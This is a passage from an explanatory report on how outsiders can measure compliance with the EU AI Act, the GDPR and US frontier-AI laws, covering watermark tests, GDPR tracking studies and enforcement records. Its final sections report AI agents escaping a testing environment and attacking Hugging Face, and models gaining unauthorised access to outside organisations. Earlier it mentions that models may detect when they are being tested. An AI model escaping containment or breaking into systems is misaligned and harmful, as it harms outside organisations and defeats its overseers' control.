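They found machine-readable marks for 19 of the 50 systems (38%), but five of those marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten companies that offered their own model in their own app marked images. The mark often disappeared when another company built an app on the same model. Nine systems (18%) added a visible label, but five of these let users remove it, for instance by paying. The other four (8%) labelled every image without letting users remove the label.

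Even the 38% may be too high. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a system as marking its images if they detected a mark or if the provider claimed in its documentation to use one. They relied on documentation because they could find public detectors for only two invisible watermarks. Meta says that it adds an invisible watermark but has not released the software that detects it. An outsider who finds no mark in an image therefore cannot tell whether the watermark is secret or missing, and relying on the provider's documentation does not test the product.

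The Act also requires the mark to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as is technically feasible. Metadata was the most common method, and six systems used nothing else, but anyone can delete it and social media sites often strip it out automatically. Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for marks in freshly saved images. Testing robustness would mean cropping and compressing each image, or posting it on a social network and downloading it again, before running the detector.

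Their result for visible labels depends on how they interpreted the law. They treated the companies behind most of these apps as deployers as well as providers, and assumed that the label had to be inside the image. A regulator might instead accept a notice next to the image, or hold the person who publishes the deepfake responsible.

Providers of systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the extra time did not cover the disclosure of deepfakes. The 50 generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested were all on the market well before August. If the test were repeated now, finding one of them without a machine-readable mark would probably show a violation, which it would not have done in October.

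The 2025 results are therefore useful mainly as a baseline. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection software and archived the images, so anyone can give the same prompts to the same systems and compare the new images with the old ones. A repeat should report detected marks separately from marks that appear only in documentation. It should also add a sample of newer apps, because those that have survived since 2025 may be the better-run ones. If the share with detectable marks has risen from 38% to, say, 80%, the products will have changed, but not necessarily because of the Act, since companies that run social networks or train new models have their own reasons to want AI-generated images marked.

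Regulators could go further than researchers by demanding the secret detectors. According to Goodwin, national authorities enforce Article 50, but the EU's AI Office directly supervises systems built on general-purpose models. The maximum fines for breaking Article 50 are the same as those for providers of general-purpose models.

### Which duties of AI developers outsiders can test

Product tests work when a law regulates something that reaches the user. Researchers can check which cookies a website stores in their browser and whether a downloaded image contains a watermark. But much of what the laws on frontier developers require happens in meetings and on internal computers, often before there is a product to test.

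| Duty | What an outsider can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system (EU) | Start a conversation and look for the notice | Very little |
| Mark AI-generated content (EU) | Generate content, alter it and run a detector | Watermarks with a secret detector |
| Respect websites' copyright opt-outs (EU) | Close some pages to crawlers and watch the server logs | Copies of those pages bought or downloaded from someone else |
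| Keep the safeguards promised in a safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Ask the released model for help it should refuse | Safeguards on models that only staff use |
| Assess catastrophic risk before release (the same states) | Read the published summary | The tests, their dates and the decision to release |
| Report critical safety incidents (the same states) | Check whether a publicly known incident appears in official totals | Incidents that nobody outside noticed |

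Testing a model's safeguards is harder than auditing a cookie banner, where there is a clear right answer. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one wording and answer it in another, so the result depends on how hard the tester tries. The model may also detect that it is being tested. Getting dangerous instructions out of a model leaves the tester in possession of them and usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

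Some tests would themselves be crimes. Goodwin reports that since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that create non-consensual nude images or child sexual abuse material. A researcher could use pictures of a consenting adult to test how an app handles nude images, but in most countries only testers with specific legal authority could safely test whether it produces child sexual abuse material.

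## Estimating what would have happened without the law

Researchers who repeat a product test every year can tell whether products have changed, but not whether a law changed them. For that, they also need to estimate the *counterfactual*, which is what the regulated companies would have done without the law. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to infer it from other companies or other periods.

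The simplest approach is to assume that companies would have carried on as before, and to treat any change after the law as its effect. This works badly when technology is changing quickly. For example, if trackers were multiplying everywhere else in the first half of 2018, the flat count that Degeling and colleagues found in Europe would mean that the GDPR had limited their growth there.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) faced this problem in *Privacy & market concentration*. They scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that made their browser appear to be in France. Each time, they counted the outside technology vendors that each site's homepage contacted, such as companies that supply advertisements, videos or visitor statistics. The average fell about 15%, from 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR took effect to 12.4 a week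 later, and three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline. By the end of the year it was back at 14.6.

Websites' use of vendors had grown by 6% in the year before the GDPR. If it had kept growing at that rate, the average would have reached about 15 vendors per website by December. On that assumption, the GDPR was still keeping the average about 0.4 vendors lower, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the effect had disappeared within about six months. This remaining effect is small, and its size depends entirely on the assumed growth rate. Johnson and colleagues therefore trust the estimate for the first week most, because little else had time to change.

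Some types of vendor also differed from the average. Use of advertising vendors fell by 24% in the first week and was still 6% down in December, while use of vendors that sell privacy compliance tools more than doubled. By December, websites had restored only a third of the vendor links they cut in the first week, and most of the rebound came from vendors that were new to the site.

### Difference-in-differences

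A better estimate of the counterfactual comes from similar companies that the law does not cover. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one:

effect = (R_after − R_before) − (U_after − U_before)

R is the average for the regulated group and U the average for the unregulated group. Here is an invented example, with the average number of trackers on two groups of websites:

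| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated websites | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| Unregulated websites | 24 | 30 | +6 |

A before-and-after comparison of the regulated websites would suggest that the law added two trackers. Difference-in-differences subtracts the increase of six at the comparison websites, giving 2 − 6 = −4, so the law left the average regulated site with four fewer trackers than the 26 it would otherwise have had.

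The figure of 26 relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the law, the regulated group would have changed by the same amount as the unregulated one. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate depends on whether "the same amount" means a number or a percentage. Trackers on the unregulated websites grew by 25%. Applying the same percentage to the regulated websites gives 25 trackers instead of 26, and an estimated effect of −3. Researchers should choose between the two before they see the results.

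*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) found a similar pattern in real data. The study followed 294 online publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with those outside it. Trackers increased in both groups, but less in the regulated one. The study estimated that the GDPR reduced trackers by about four per publisher, or 14.79%, relative to the control group. A before-and-after comparison of the regulated publishers alone would have shown an increase in tracking.

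The data from Miller and colleagues run for 19 months after the GDPR took effect, which makes it less likely that the law's effect on tracking disappeared in 2018, as the rebound had seemed to suggest. The two studies disagree about advertising. Miller and colleagues found a limited effect on advertising trackers and a stronger one on trackers that collect and share personal data, whereas Johnson and colleagues found that advertising vendors were among those whose use fell most. The two teams classified trackers differently and studied different sites, so it is hard to tell which result is more accurate.

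### Event studies

The example above has only one measurement before the law and one after. With more measurements, a researcher can run an *event study*, which estimates the gap between the two groups in each month or quarter and compares it with the gap just before the law took effect.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used one to study what companies store on their computers, which outsiders can rarely see. A large cloud-computing provider gave them monthly records of how much data its customers stored and how much computing they did. They compared about 16,300 European companies with 16,400 American ones from July 2015 to March 2020, using this equation:

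log(Y_it) = Σ β_q × (quarter q) × EU_i + α_i + τ_kqs + ε_it

Y_it is the amount of data that company *i* stored in month *t*. EU_i is 1 for a European company and 0 for an American one. The term α_i accounts for each company's usual level of storage, and τ_kqs accounts for changes over time within each combination of industry and size, so a small European software company is compared with small American software companies. ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The results of interest are the β_q, which measure the gap between European and American companies in each quarter relative to the gap in the last quarter before the GDPR, which has no β_q of its own.

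The β_q before the law are a partial check on parallel trends. If European and American companies had already been drifting apart in 2017, these values would move steadily away from zero. Demirer and colleagues found them all close to zero. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because the assumption concerns what would have happened after May 2018 without the law. Even if the two groups had moved together for years, something other than the law could have affected one of them after that date.

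In the first year after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 12.9% less data than comparable American companies, and in the second year they stored 25.7% less. These figures are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large falls. The exact second-year figure is about 23%, with a margin of error from 19% to 26%. Computing fell by 15.4% in the second year on the same logarithmic scale. The effect seemed to level off in late 2020, although by then the pandemic had made the comparison less reliable.

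How the change unfolds over time matters too. Websites dropped vendors within days and then added new ones, while companies took two years to reduce their storage. A researcher who measured both only once, a month after the deadline, would have concluded that the GDPR strongly affected websites but hardly affected storage.

### Less data in storage, but defective notices

Companies cut their storage a lot, even though the crawls described earlier found that most websites with a way to refuse cookies probably kept collecting data after a refusal. The GDPR gave companies different reasons to act in the two cases. It made data more expensive to hold, because a company has to secure it, answer people who ask for a copy or a deletion, and risk a fine if someone steals it. Much of this cost grows with the amount of data, so a company can save money by storing less, even if no regulator ever checks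 on it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the price of data.

A company could save money by clearing out its stored data, but adding a working "reject" button to its cookie banner would cost it money. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that the price of an advertisement falls by half when the advertiser cannot recognise the visitor through a cookie. European regulators also didn't fine any website for its cookie practices under the GDPR until December 2020.

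The scans that showed vendor numbers falling also show evidence of defective consent. The researchers' software never clicked on anything, so every vendor it recorded had been contacted without the visitor's agreement. Even at the lowest point, the average site contacted 12.4 vendors this way. The Irish and Dutch regulators said that contacting vendors before getting consent broke the rules. Mobile apps had similar faults. *A Fait Accompli?* (2021) reports that consent to tracking was widely absent from Android apps tested in August 2020. The apps that did ask contacted an average of 3.7 tracking addresses before the user agreed and 4.2 afterwards.

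Cookies do not fully explain the fall in storage. Storage fell more among companies that used the provider's web services, but it also fell among those that did not, and it fell most in manufacturing. Advertising may also have changed. *How GDPR Changed the Game for Display Advertising* (American Marketing Association, 2025) reports that a difference-in-differences study of 3.7 billion advertisement views at one large American publisher found that advertisements performed worse after the GDPR, as one would expect if advertisers knew less about the people they were trying to reach.

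Even so, the fall in storage may not all be substantive compliance. The cloud provider's records count gigabytes and don't show whether the files contain personal data. Demirer and colleagues argue that companies did more than delete unused files, because computing fell too. But if the GDPR slowed the growth of European businesses, both storage and computing would have fallen without anyone handling data more carefully. The fall is also measured relative to American companies, so European companies may have deleted nothing and only added data more slowly.

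### Why less data may not mean better protection

Even when companies actually hold less personal data, the people it describes may be no safer. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studies a company that places advertisements on many of the world's largest travel websites. The company uses cookies to recognise visitors, predicts whether each will buy, and shows competitors' offers to those who probably won't. Visitors who refuse consent disappear from its records, so Aridor and colleagues could infer how many people refused by comparing European countries with countries where the GDPR did not apply.

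The GDPR reduced the number of cookies the company observed by about 12.5% in the short period studied. But the remaining visitors were 8% more trackable, meaning that the company saw a larger share of them more than once. Its predictions did not become significantly worse. Advertisers gradually paid more for the remaining visitors, and the estimated loss of revenue was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

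An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten people each visit a travel website three times. Eight keep their cookies, while two delete them after every visit, so those two look like six different people. The company sees 14 visitors and recognises 8 of them (57%) when they return. Then the law requires a consent notice, and the two people who were deleting their cookies refuse them. The company now sees eight visitors and recognises all of them when they return. It has 43% fewer cookies, but it knows as much as before about the eight people it could already track, and its records are more accurate without the six false visitors. The two who refused gained little, since they were already protecting themselves.

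Aridor and colleagues think this explains part of their result. Occasional visitors may also trust a website less and refuse more often, which leaves the regular ones. Either way, a 12.5% fall in cookies doesn't mean that 12.5% of people gained privacy they had lacked. The researchers also point out that many websites only partly complied, so the figure describes the GDPR as websites applied it in 2018. A working "reject" button on every site might have produced a larger fall.

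When websites dropped vendors, they usually kept the largest. Johnson and colleagues found that Google's share of all links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9% in the first week. A standard index of market concentration rose by 19% among vendors likely to handle personal data, but by only 6% among the others. Google also lost websites, though fewer than its competitors did, so its larger share doesn't mean it collected more data than before. The change was probably an improvement for someone worried about a leak from an obscure advertising company, but less of one for someone worried about how much data one company holds.

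A count of cookies, vendors or gigabytes therefore measures what companies do, not how well people are protected. To measure protection, researchers would need to compare harms such as data breaches, identity theft or unwanted disclosures across the same two groups. The GDPR also required companies to report breaches, so breach counts are as hard to compare over time as counts of AI incidents.

### How the comparison can go wrong

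Four problems are common in studies of this kind. The table shows how each would distort the earlier example, in which the true effect of the law was −4 trackers.

| Problem | What happens in the example | Estimated effect | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies act early | Regulated websites drop a tracker before the first count, which is then 19 | 3 − 6 = −3 | The regulated group starts to change before the law's date |
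| The rules spread | Unregulated websites drop two trackers as well, and end at 28 | 2 − 4 = −2 | The unregulated group changes course on the law's date |
| Companies leave the sample | The regulated websites with the most trackers close, and the rest average 20 | 0 − 6 = −6 | One group shrinks faster than the other |
| Something else happens | An advertising company withdraws a tracker from the regulated websites for its own reasons, which leaves 21 | 1 − 6 = −5 | The change begins on the wrong date, or also appears where the law does not apply |

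Companies may respond to a law before it takes effect. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave companies two years to prepare. If they had used that time to delete stored data, a baseline from early 2018 would already include part of the law's effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a baseline from before the law was passed, or by excluding the months between its passage and its start. Few companies seem to have acted early on the GDPR. Demirer and colleagues cite a survey in which only 10% expected to comply before the deadline, and their event study shows little change before it.

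Johnson and colleagues had a weaker baseline because they made only one scan before the deadline, in the final two days. They found in other researchers' data that vendor use had been stable or rising until then. Any early removals would have made their estimate too small, so it is still useful as a minimum.

Early action is probably a bigger problem for studies of the laws on frontier developers. The main companies already had safety frameworks, so a study with a baseline from December 2025 would attribute very little to SB 53, even if some companies had published their frameworks because they expected a law.

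A law can change what companies do outside its jurisdiction. For an American website with some European users, it can be cheaper to follow the GDPR everywhere than to run two versions of the site. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* reports that even websites based outside the EU with non-EU audiences reduced their use of third-party vendors in the six months after the GDPR. Using such sites as a control group would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. This may have affected the estimate of four trackers per publisher, which uses non-EU publishers for comparison.

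One solution is to look for companies with as little connection to the regulated market as possible. Demirer and colleagues used companies that stored data only in American data centres, reasoning that few of them would have European customers or staff. They left out companies with data on both sides of the Atlantic because these might have moved files from Europe to America, which would have lowered the European total, raised the American one and so exaggerated the effect. Their results therefore do not cover multinationals, which hold a great deal of personal data. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most of them sell throughout the United States, so there may be no unaffected group to use.

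Another approach is to compare companies that are more and less exposed to the law, but exposure can be hard to judge. For example, a website's share of European readers can be a misleading measure of its exposure to the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with mostly European readers responded to the GDPR by cutting about half as many vendors as websites with a small European readership. They suspect that this is because the GDPR sets its maximum fines as a share of worldwide revenue, so a site with few European readers risks a large fine to earn a little income from them.

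Some American news sites responded to the GDPR by blocking European readers. The *Chicago Tribune*'s site went from 55 vendors to one, and the *Los Angeles Times*'s from 63 to one, because visitors from France could no longer see the newspaper. In the data, this looks like a large improvement in privacy. Johnson and colleagues found only 42 blocking sites among more than 27,000, too few to affect the average, but they had to check unusual cases by hand to find this out.

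The problem is much more serious for mobile apps, which enter and leave app stores quickly. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) searched the code of 958,270 Android apps from the UK store in 2017 and 1,000,750 in early 2020 for tracking companies' addresses. The median app contained 9 such addresses in 2017 and 11 in 2020, and the median number of companies behind them was 5 in both years. They concluded that tracking had changed little. But only 33.9% of the earlier apps were still in the store in 2020. If those apps had removed trackers while new apps arrived with more, the medians could have stayed much the same.

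Kollnig and colleagues state that their study cannot show whether the GDPR caused any change. It has no unregulated group, so it cannot rule out that tracking would have grown much faster without the law. Reading an app's code also doesn't show whether a tracker starts only after the user consents. The result is still evidence against any claim that the GDPR caused developers to remove trackers from their apps.

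Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same companies over time and reporting how many left each group. Demirer and colleagues studied only established customers of the cloud provider, and found that European companies were less likely than American ones to stop using it after the GDPR. To check whether customers had moved their data to a competitor or to their own machines, they repeated the analysis for companies that used no other cloud provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers. The results were similar. Where many companies have left, researchers can calculate the highest and lowest effects possible given the missing data, as Gerchick and colleagues did for job applicants of unknown race or sex.

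**Other events at the same time.** *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and reported that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. If this is right, the GDPR damaged app development far more than most other research suggests.

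Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it began the first large clear-out of outdated apps in the store's ten-year history. The dates fit this explanation better than they fit the GDPR. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018 and another half a million by the end of April, all before the GDPR applied. The number then held steady until 19 May, six days before the deadline, and fell by a further 750,000 by October.

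The Oxford researchers also looked at Apple's App Store, where the number of apps fell by about a tenth after the GDPR, much as it had been falling before. The GDPR applies to Apple's apps too, so the store can't serve as an unregulated control group, but it can help check whether the law caused the loss of Android apps. If the GDPR made a third of Android apps unviable, it should also have driven many apps out of Apple's store. The check isn't conclusive, because the neglected apps that the GDPR might have driven out had probably already left Apple's store, which charges developers $99 a year, whereas Google charges $25 once.

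The later fall on Google's store did begin close to the deadline, and the removal of old apps does not explain why fewer new ones arrived. The Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter reviews and a change to its search results may have reduced the number of new apps. The GDPR may have driven out some apps, but the figure of a third is very likely too high. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the work by Janßen and colleagues, adds that European apps became less intrusive. That too could have happened without any developer changing an app, if the most intrusive ones left.

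Researchers can guard against such coincidences by using daily or weekly data to see whether a change began on the law's date. They can also end the study before the next big event, as Demirer and colleagues did when they stopped in March 2020 to exclude the pandemic's effects. Neither method separates two causes that operate in the same weeks. Separating them for the Play Store would require a list of which apps Google removed and which ones their developers withdrew, and only Google has that list.

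## Reading an enforcement record

A regulator with the right powers could order Google to hand over that list. Regulators publish much less detail about their own work, usually a count of complaints, decisions and fines. If the count shows few fines, the law's supporters may conclude that companies obey it, while its critics may conclude that nobody enforces it.

Three quantities determine the count:

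recorded violations = true violations × chance of detection × chance of action

The chance of detection is the share of true violations that the regulator learns about. The chance of action is the share of detected violations that end in a formal finding, such as a fine, rather than a dropped case or a private settlement. The formula leaves out mistaken findings against companies that complied.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 companies under the same law, and each country's regulator fines 18 of them in a year.

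| | Companies breaking the law | Chance of detection | Chance of action | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide compliance, strong enforcement | 30 | 80% | 75% | 18 |
| Wide violation, weak enforcement | 600 | 10% | 30% | 18 |

In the first country 97% of companies comply, and in the second 40% do. The number of fines gives no hint of the difference.

Trends in fines can also mislead. Suppose the second regulator hires inspectors and raises its chance of detection from 10% to 30%, which frightens half the violators into complying. It will now issue 300 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 27 fines, 50% more than before, even though violations have halved.

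### Estimating the violations nobody recorded

Economists have a formal remedy, which began with nuclear power. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than 1,000 inspections by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to model how often plants broke the rules. The models allowed for violations that inspectors missed and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein later generalised the approach under the name *detection-controlled estimation*. It splits the chance of a recorded violation into two parts and estimates them together:

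P(recorded violation) = P(violation, given the company) × P(detection, given the inspection)

P(clean record) = 1 − P(recorded violation)

The second line treats clean records as a mix of those from companies that complied and those from companies whose violations the inspector missed. A computer then searches for the values that make the observed pattern of clean and bad inspections most likely.

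To separate the two parts convincingly, a researcher needs something that affects detection but not the violation itself, such as which inspector visited. Suppose two inspectors each visit 100 plants chosen at random. One records violations at 30 plants and the other at 15. The two groups should contain about the same number of violators, so the second inspector probably detects violations about half as often. The true rate is then at least about 30%, but it would be 60% if the first inspector also misses half. To choose between these values, the researcher has to make assumptions about the mathematical form of the two parts.

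Sending both inspectors to the same plants gives a firmer answer. Suppose they visit the same 100 plants without conferring and again find violations at 30 and 15, with 10 plants on both lists. The first inspector found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests that the first detects two thirds of violating plants and that the true total is 30 ÷ ⅔ = 45. If both inspectors notice glaring faults and miss subtle ones, the true total is higher. New York came close to such a double inspection when the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at companies where the city's department had found one problem.

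Regulators rarely choose whom to inspect at random. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* points out that a regulator may watch a plant more or less closely depending on how safe it thinks the plant is. A plant with many recorded violations may be badly run or just closely watched. Even close supervision misses a lot. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that senior managers at the US nuclear regulator once estimated that inspectors witness or evaluate 5% of a plant's activities each year. Inspectors concentrate on the equipment that matters most, so their chance of catching a dangerous fault is probably higher than 5%.

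### The GDPR's record

The GDPR has the longest enforcement record of the laws discussed here. The first four rows of the table come from the European Commission's 2024 review. The last two come from the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026*, whose count is newer but unofficial.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to national authorities | More than 100,000 a year | Up to 2023 |
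| Investigations the authorities began themselves | More than 20,000 | May 2018 to late 2023 |
| Complaints settled amicably | More than 20,000 | May 2018 to late 2023 |
| Fines | More than 6,680, worth about €4.2 billion | May 2018 to late 2023 |
| Total fines, DLA Piper's count | €7.1 billion | May 2018 to 10 January 2026 |
| Fines by Ireland, DLA Piper's count | €4.04 billion | May 2018 to January 2026 |

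Ireland accounts for 57% of the money because of the "one-stop shop", under which the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads any cross-border case. Google, Meta, TikTok and many others have that office in Ireland. Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023, the largest ever according to DLA Piper, makes up a sixth of all GDPR fines by value. A handful of Irish cases dominate the total, so a plot of the yearly totals would mostly show when those cases ended.

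The size of a fine also depends on who decides it. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other countries' authorities objected, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million for the same conduct.

Companies have paid only a small part of the fines regulators have imposed. By early 2026 the Irish regulator had collected about €20 million of its €4 billion in fines, because it cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it. The companies with the largest fines had appealed. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, and a court there did not reject the company's appeal until March 2025. These delays matter for any study of deterrence because a company that expects to pay in six years, if at all, has less reason to change now.

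In the Commission's review, the typical time to handle a complaint ranged from one month to a year, depending on the country. Big cross-border cases take much longer. The privacy campaign group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the Irish regulator reached its decisions at the end of 2022.

The group noyb calculated in *Data Protection Day*, using the European Data Protection Board's statistics, that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities end in a fine. The Commission's figures give a similar rate of 1.2%, or 6,680 fines out of about 550,000 complaints (100,000 a year for about 5.5 years). Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, accuses the authorities of often acting in companies' interests. Decision Marketing's *Revealed* reports that noyb contrasted the authorities' record with the 3.7 million speeding tickets Spain issued in 2022.

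Regulators usually reply to such criticism that fines are only one of their tools. They can also order a company to change, reprimand it or broker a settlement, and many complaints concern a single unanswered request or turn out to be unfounded. This reply is a fair objection to the speeding comparison, because a speed camera records only cars that exceeded the limit, but it doesn't show that settlements change what companies generally do. A company that deletes one complainant's data to end a case may go on handling everyone else's as before, and the authorities seldom publish enough about a settlement for outsiders to check.

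The 1.3% figure is closest to the chance of action in the formula. It doesn't measure how many violations never led to a complaint, or what share of companies comply. It is also a poor guide to which regulators change conduct. France ranked near the bottom of noyb's list of countries by this measure, yet some of the clearest examples of a company changing its product after a fine come from the French regulator.

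The EU has since changed the procedure through a regulation adopted in November 2025, which applies from April 2027. The regulation gives authorities 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, or up to 27 months for the most complex ones. It also lets them close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object. Researchers who compare fines before and after April 2027 will need to allow for both changes, because faster decisions would raise the number of fines for a time and early settlements would lower it, even if companies had not changed how they treat personal data.

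### What companies did after a regulator or campaigner acted

A better use of an enforcement record is to compare what the company's product did before and after each action. This is possible with cookie banners because anyone can see them. They also fall under the ePrivacy Directive, which has no one-stop shop, so the French regulator could act against Google and Facebook without waiting for the Irish regulator.

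At the end of 2021 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users in France could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It gave both companies three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day they were late. In April 2022 Google began adding a "Reject all" button beside "Accept all" on Search and YouTube, first in France and then across the rest of Europe. Facebook also added a button to decline optional cookies.

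This is strong evidence of an effect on the product, because the regulator had named the fault, the change followed within months, and Google said it had redesigned the banner in response to the regulator's guidance. The change probably reduced tracking as well, since removing such a button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points in the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues. But the change was narrow. In September 2025 the same regulator fined Google €325 million, partly for a similar problem in account creation, where Google steered people towards advertising cookies.

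On the same day, the regulator fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, in part because its site kept storing cookies after visitors clicked "Refuse all". A researcher who counted "Refuse all" buttons would have recorded an improvement at Shein.

**Warnings without a fine.** In May 2021 noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies whose cookie banners it considered unlawful. Each draft came with instructions for fixing the banner and an offer not to file the complaint if the company did so within a month. The companies corrected 42% of the violations in that time, but 82% of companies still had at least one left, and noyb filed 422 complaints that August. A company that added a "reject" button but still offered no easy way to withdraw consent contributed to both percentages, because the first counts corrected violations and the second counts companies with any violation left.

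Companies made these corrections before any authority ruled on the complaints, so none of the corrections would appear in an official record. But noyb chose the websites and measured the results itself, and it reported no comparison with similar sites that received no letter. Companies might have fixed some of the 42% that month anyway.

Regulators reach few companies, so enforcement would achieve little if it changed only those companies. The French regulator counted cookies on popular French websites, nearly all of which it had never fined. Between January 2021 and August 2022, the share of sites that stored more than six third-party cookies fell from 24% to 12%, and the share that stored none rose from 20% to 29%. Dimova and colleagues' long-run data also show "reject" options spreading among European sites in general.

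Fear of a fine is one plausible reason. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and about six in ten said the same of fines against other companies. These are opinions from people whose jobs become more important when fines are large. But the French regulator had also published new guidance with a March 2021 compliance deadline, and some browsers had started to block third-party cookies. To isolate the effect of the fines, a researcher would have to find similar sites that received the same guidance but had less reason to fear the French regulator. The response was also incomplete, since more than half of the cookie notices in Bouhoula and colleagues' later crawl still offered no way to refuse.

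### The AI Act's first four months

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models will produce a simpler record because the Commission alone enforces them (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so no single country can become a bottleneck as Ireland has for the GDPR. The Commission gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and had fined nobody by early December. A researcher can infer almost nothing about compliance from the absence of fines so soon, and developers had published dozens of training-data summaries even without them.

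The Commission can demand documents and answers, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer that hides a problem therefore adds a second risk to the original one. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase any fine (European Commission, *Article 101*).

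The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request far more access for evaluations than any outside researcher can obtain. The Commission may ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and all the access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for a company to learn the test and prepare for it, as Volkswagen did. The model itself may still detect that it is being tested.

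According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

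Cornelißen reports that, according to a Commission spokesman, the first requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) also reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. A developer could therefore have avoided a formal request in August by cooperating early, whatever its safety practices, so receiving one does not show that the Commission suspected a violation.

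OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs after incidents during tests in the summer. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to an official quoted in a Reuters report carried by Euronext. In September the Commission confirmed receiving another incident report from OpenAI, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

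Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and then made formal requests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked for more detail in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported, citing Bloomberg, that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it was still assessing the replies.

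The Commission depended on the developers to report the July incidents. Its independent scientific advisers worry that many other incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should make it more likely to detect violations. How likely it is to act on them depends partly on staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. If the Office becomes more likely both to detect violations and to act on them, recorded violations could rise in 2027 even as developers become more careful.

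### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly" does not apply to such work and that its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping during tests. He argued that it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

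An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act can be enforced once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

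The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which seems to help the Commission, but an unplanned break-in hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. At least one duty does begin before release, since the European Commission says that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This does not settle whether the duty to reduce risks begins as early.

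If the lawyers are right, the number of recorded violations could stay at zero no matter how many agents escape during tests. Outsiders would know about the incidents but could not count them as breaches, which is again the problem of null compliance. A study of the Act should therefore count incidents separately from violations.

### What the requests could reveal

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the part of their work that outsiders see least.

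| Question | What a full answer could reveal | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
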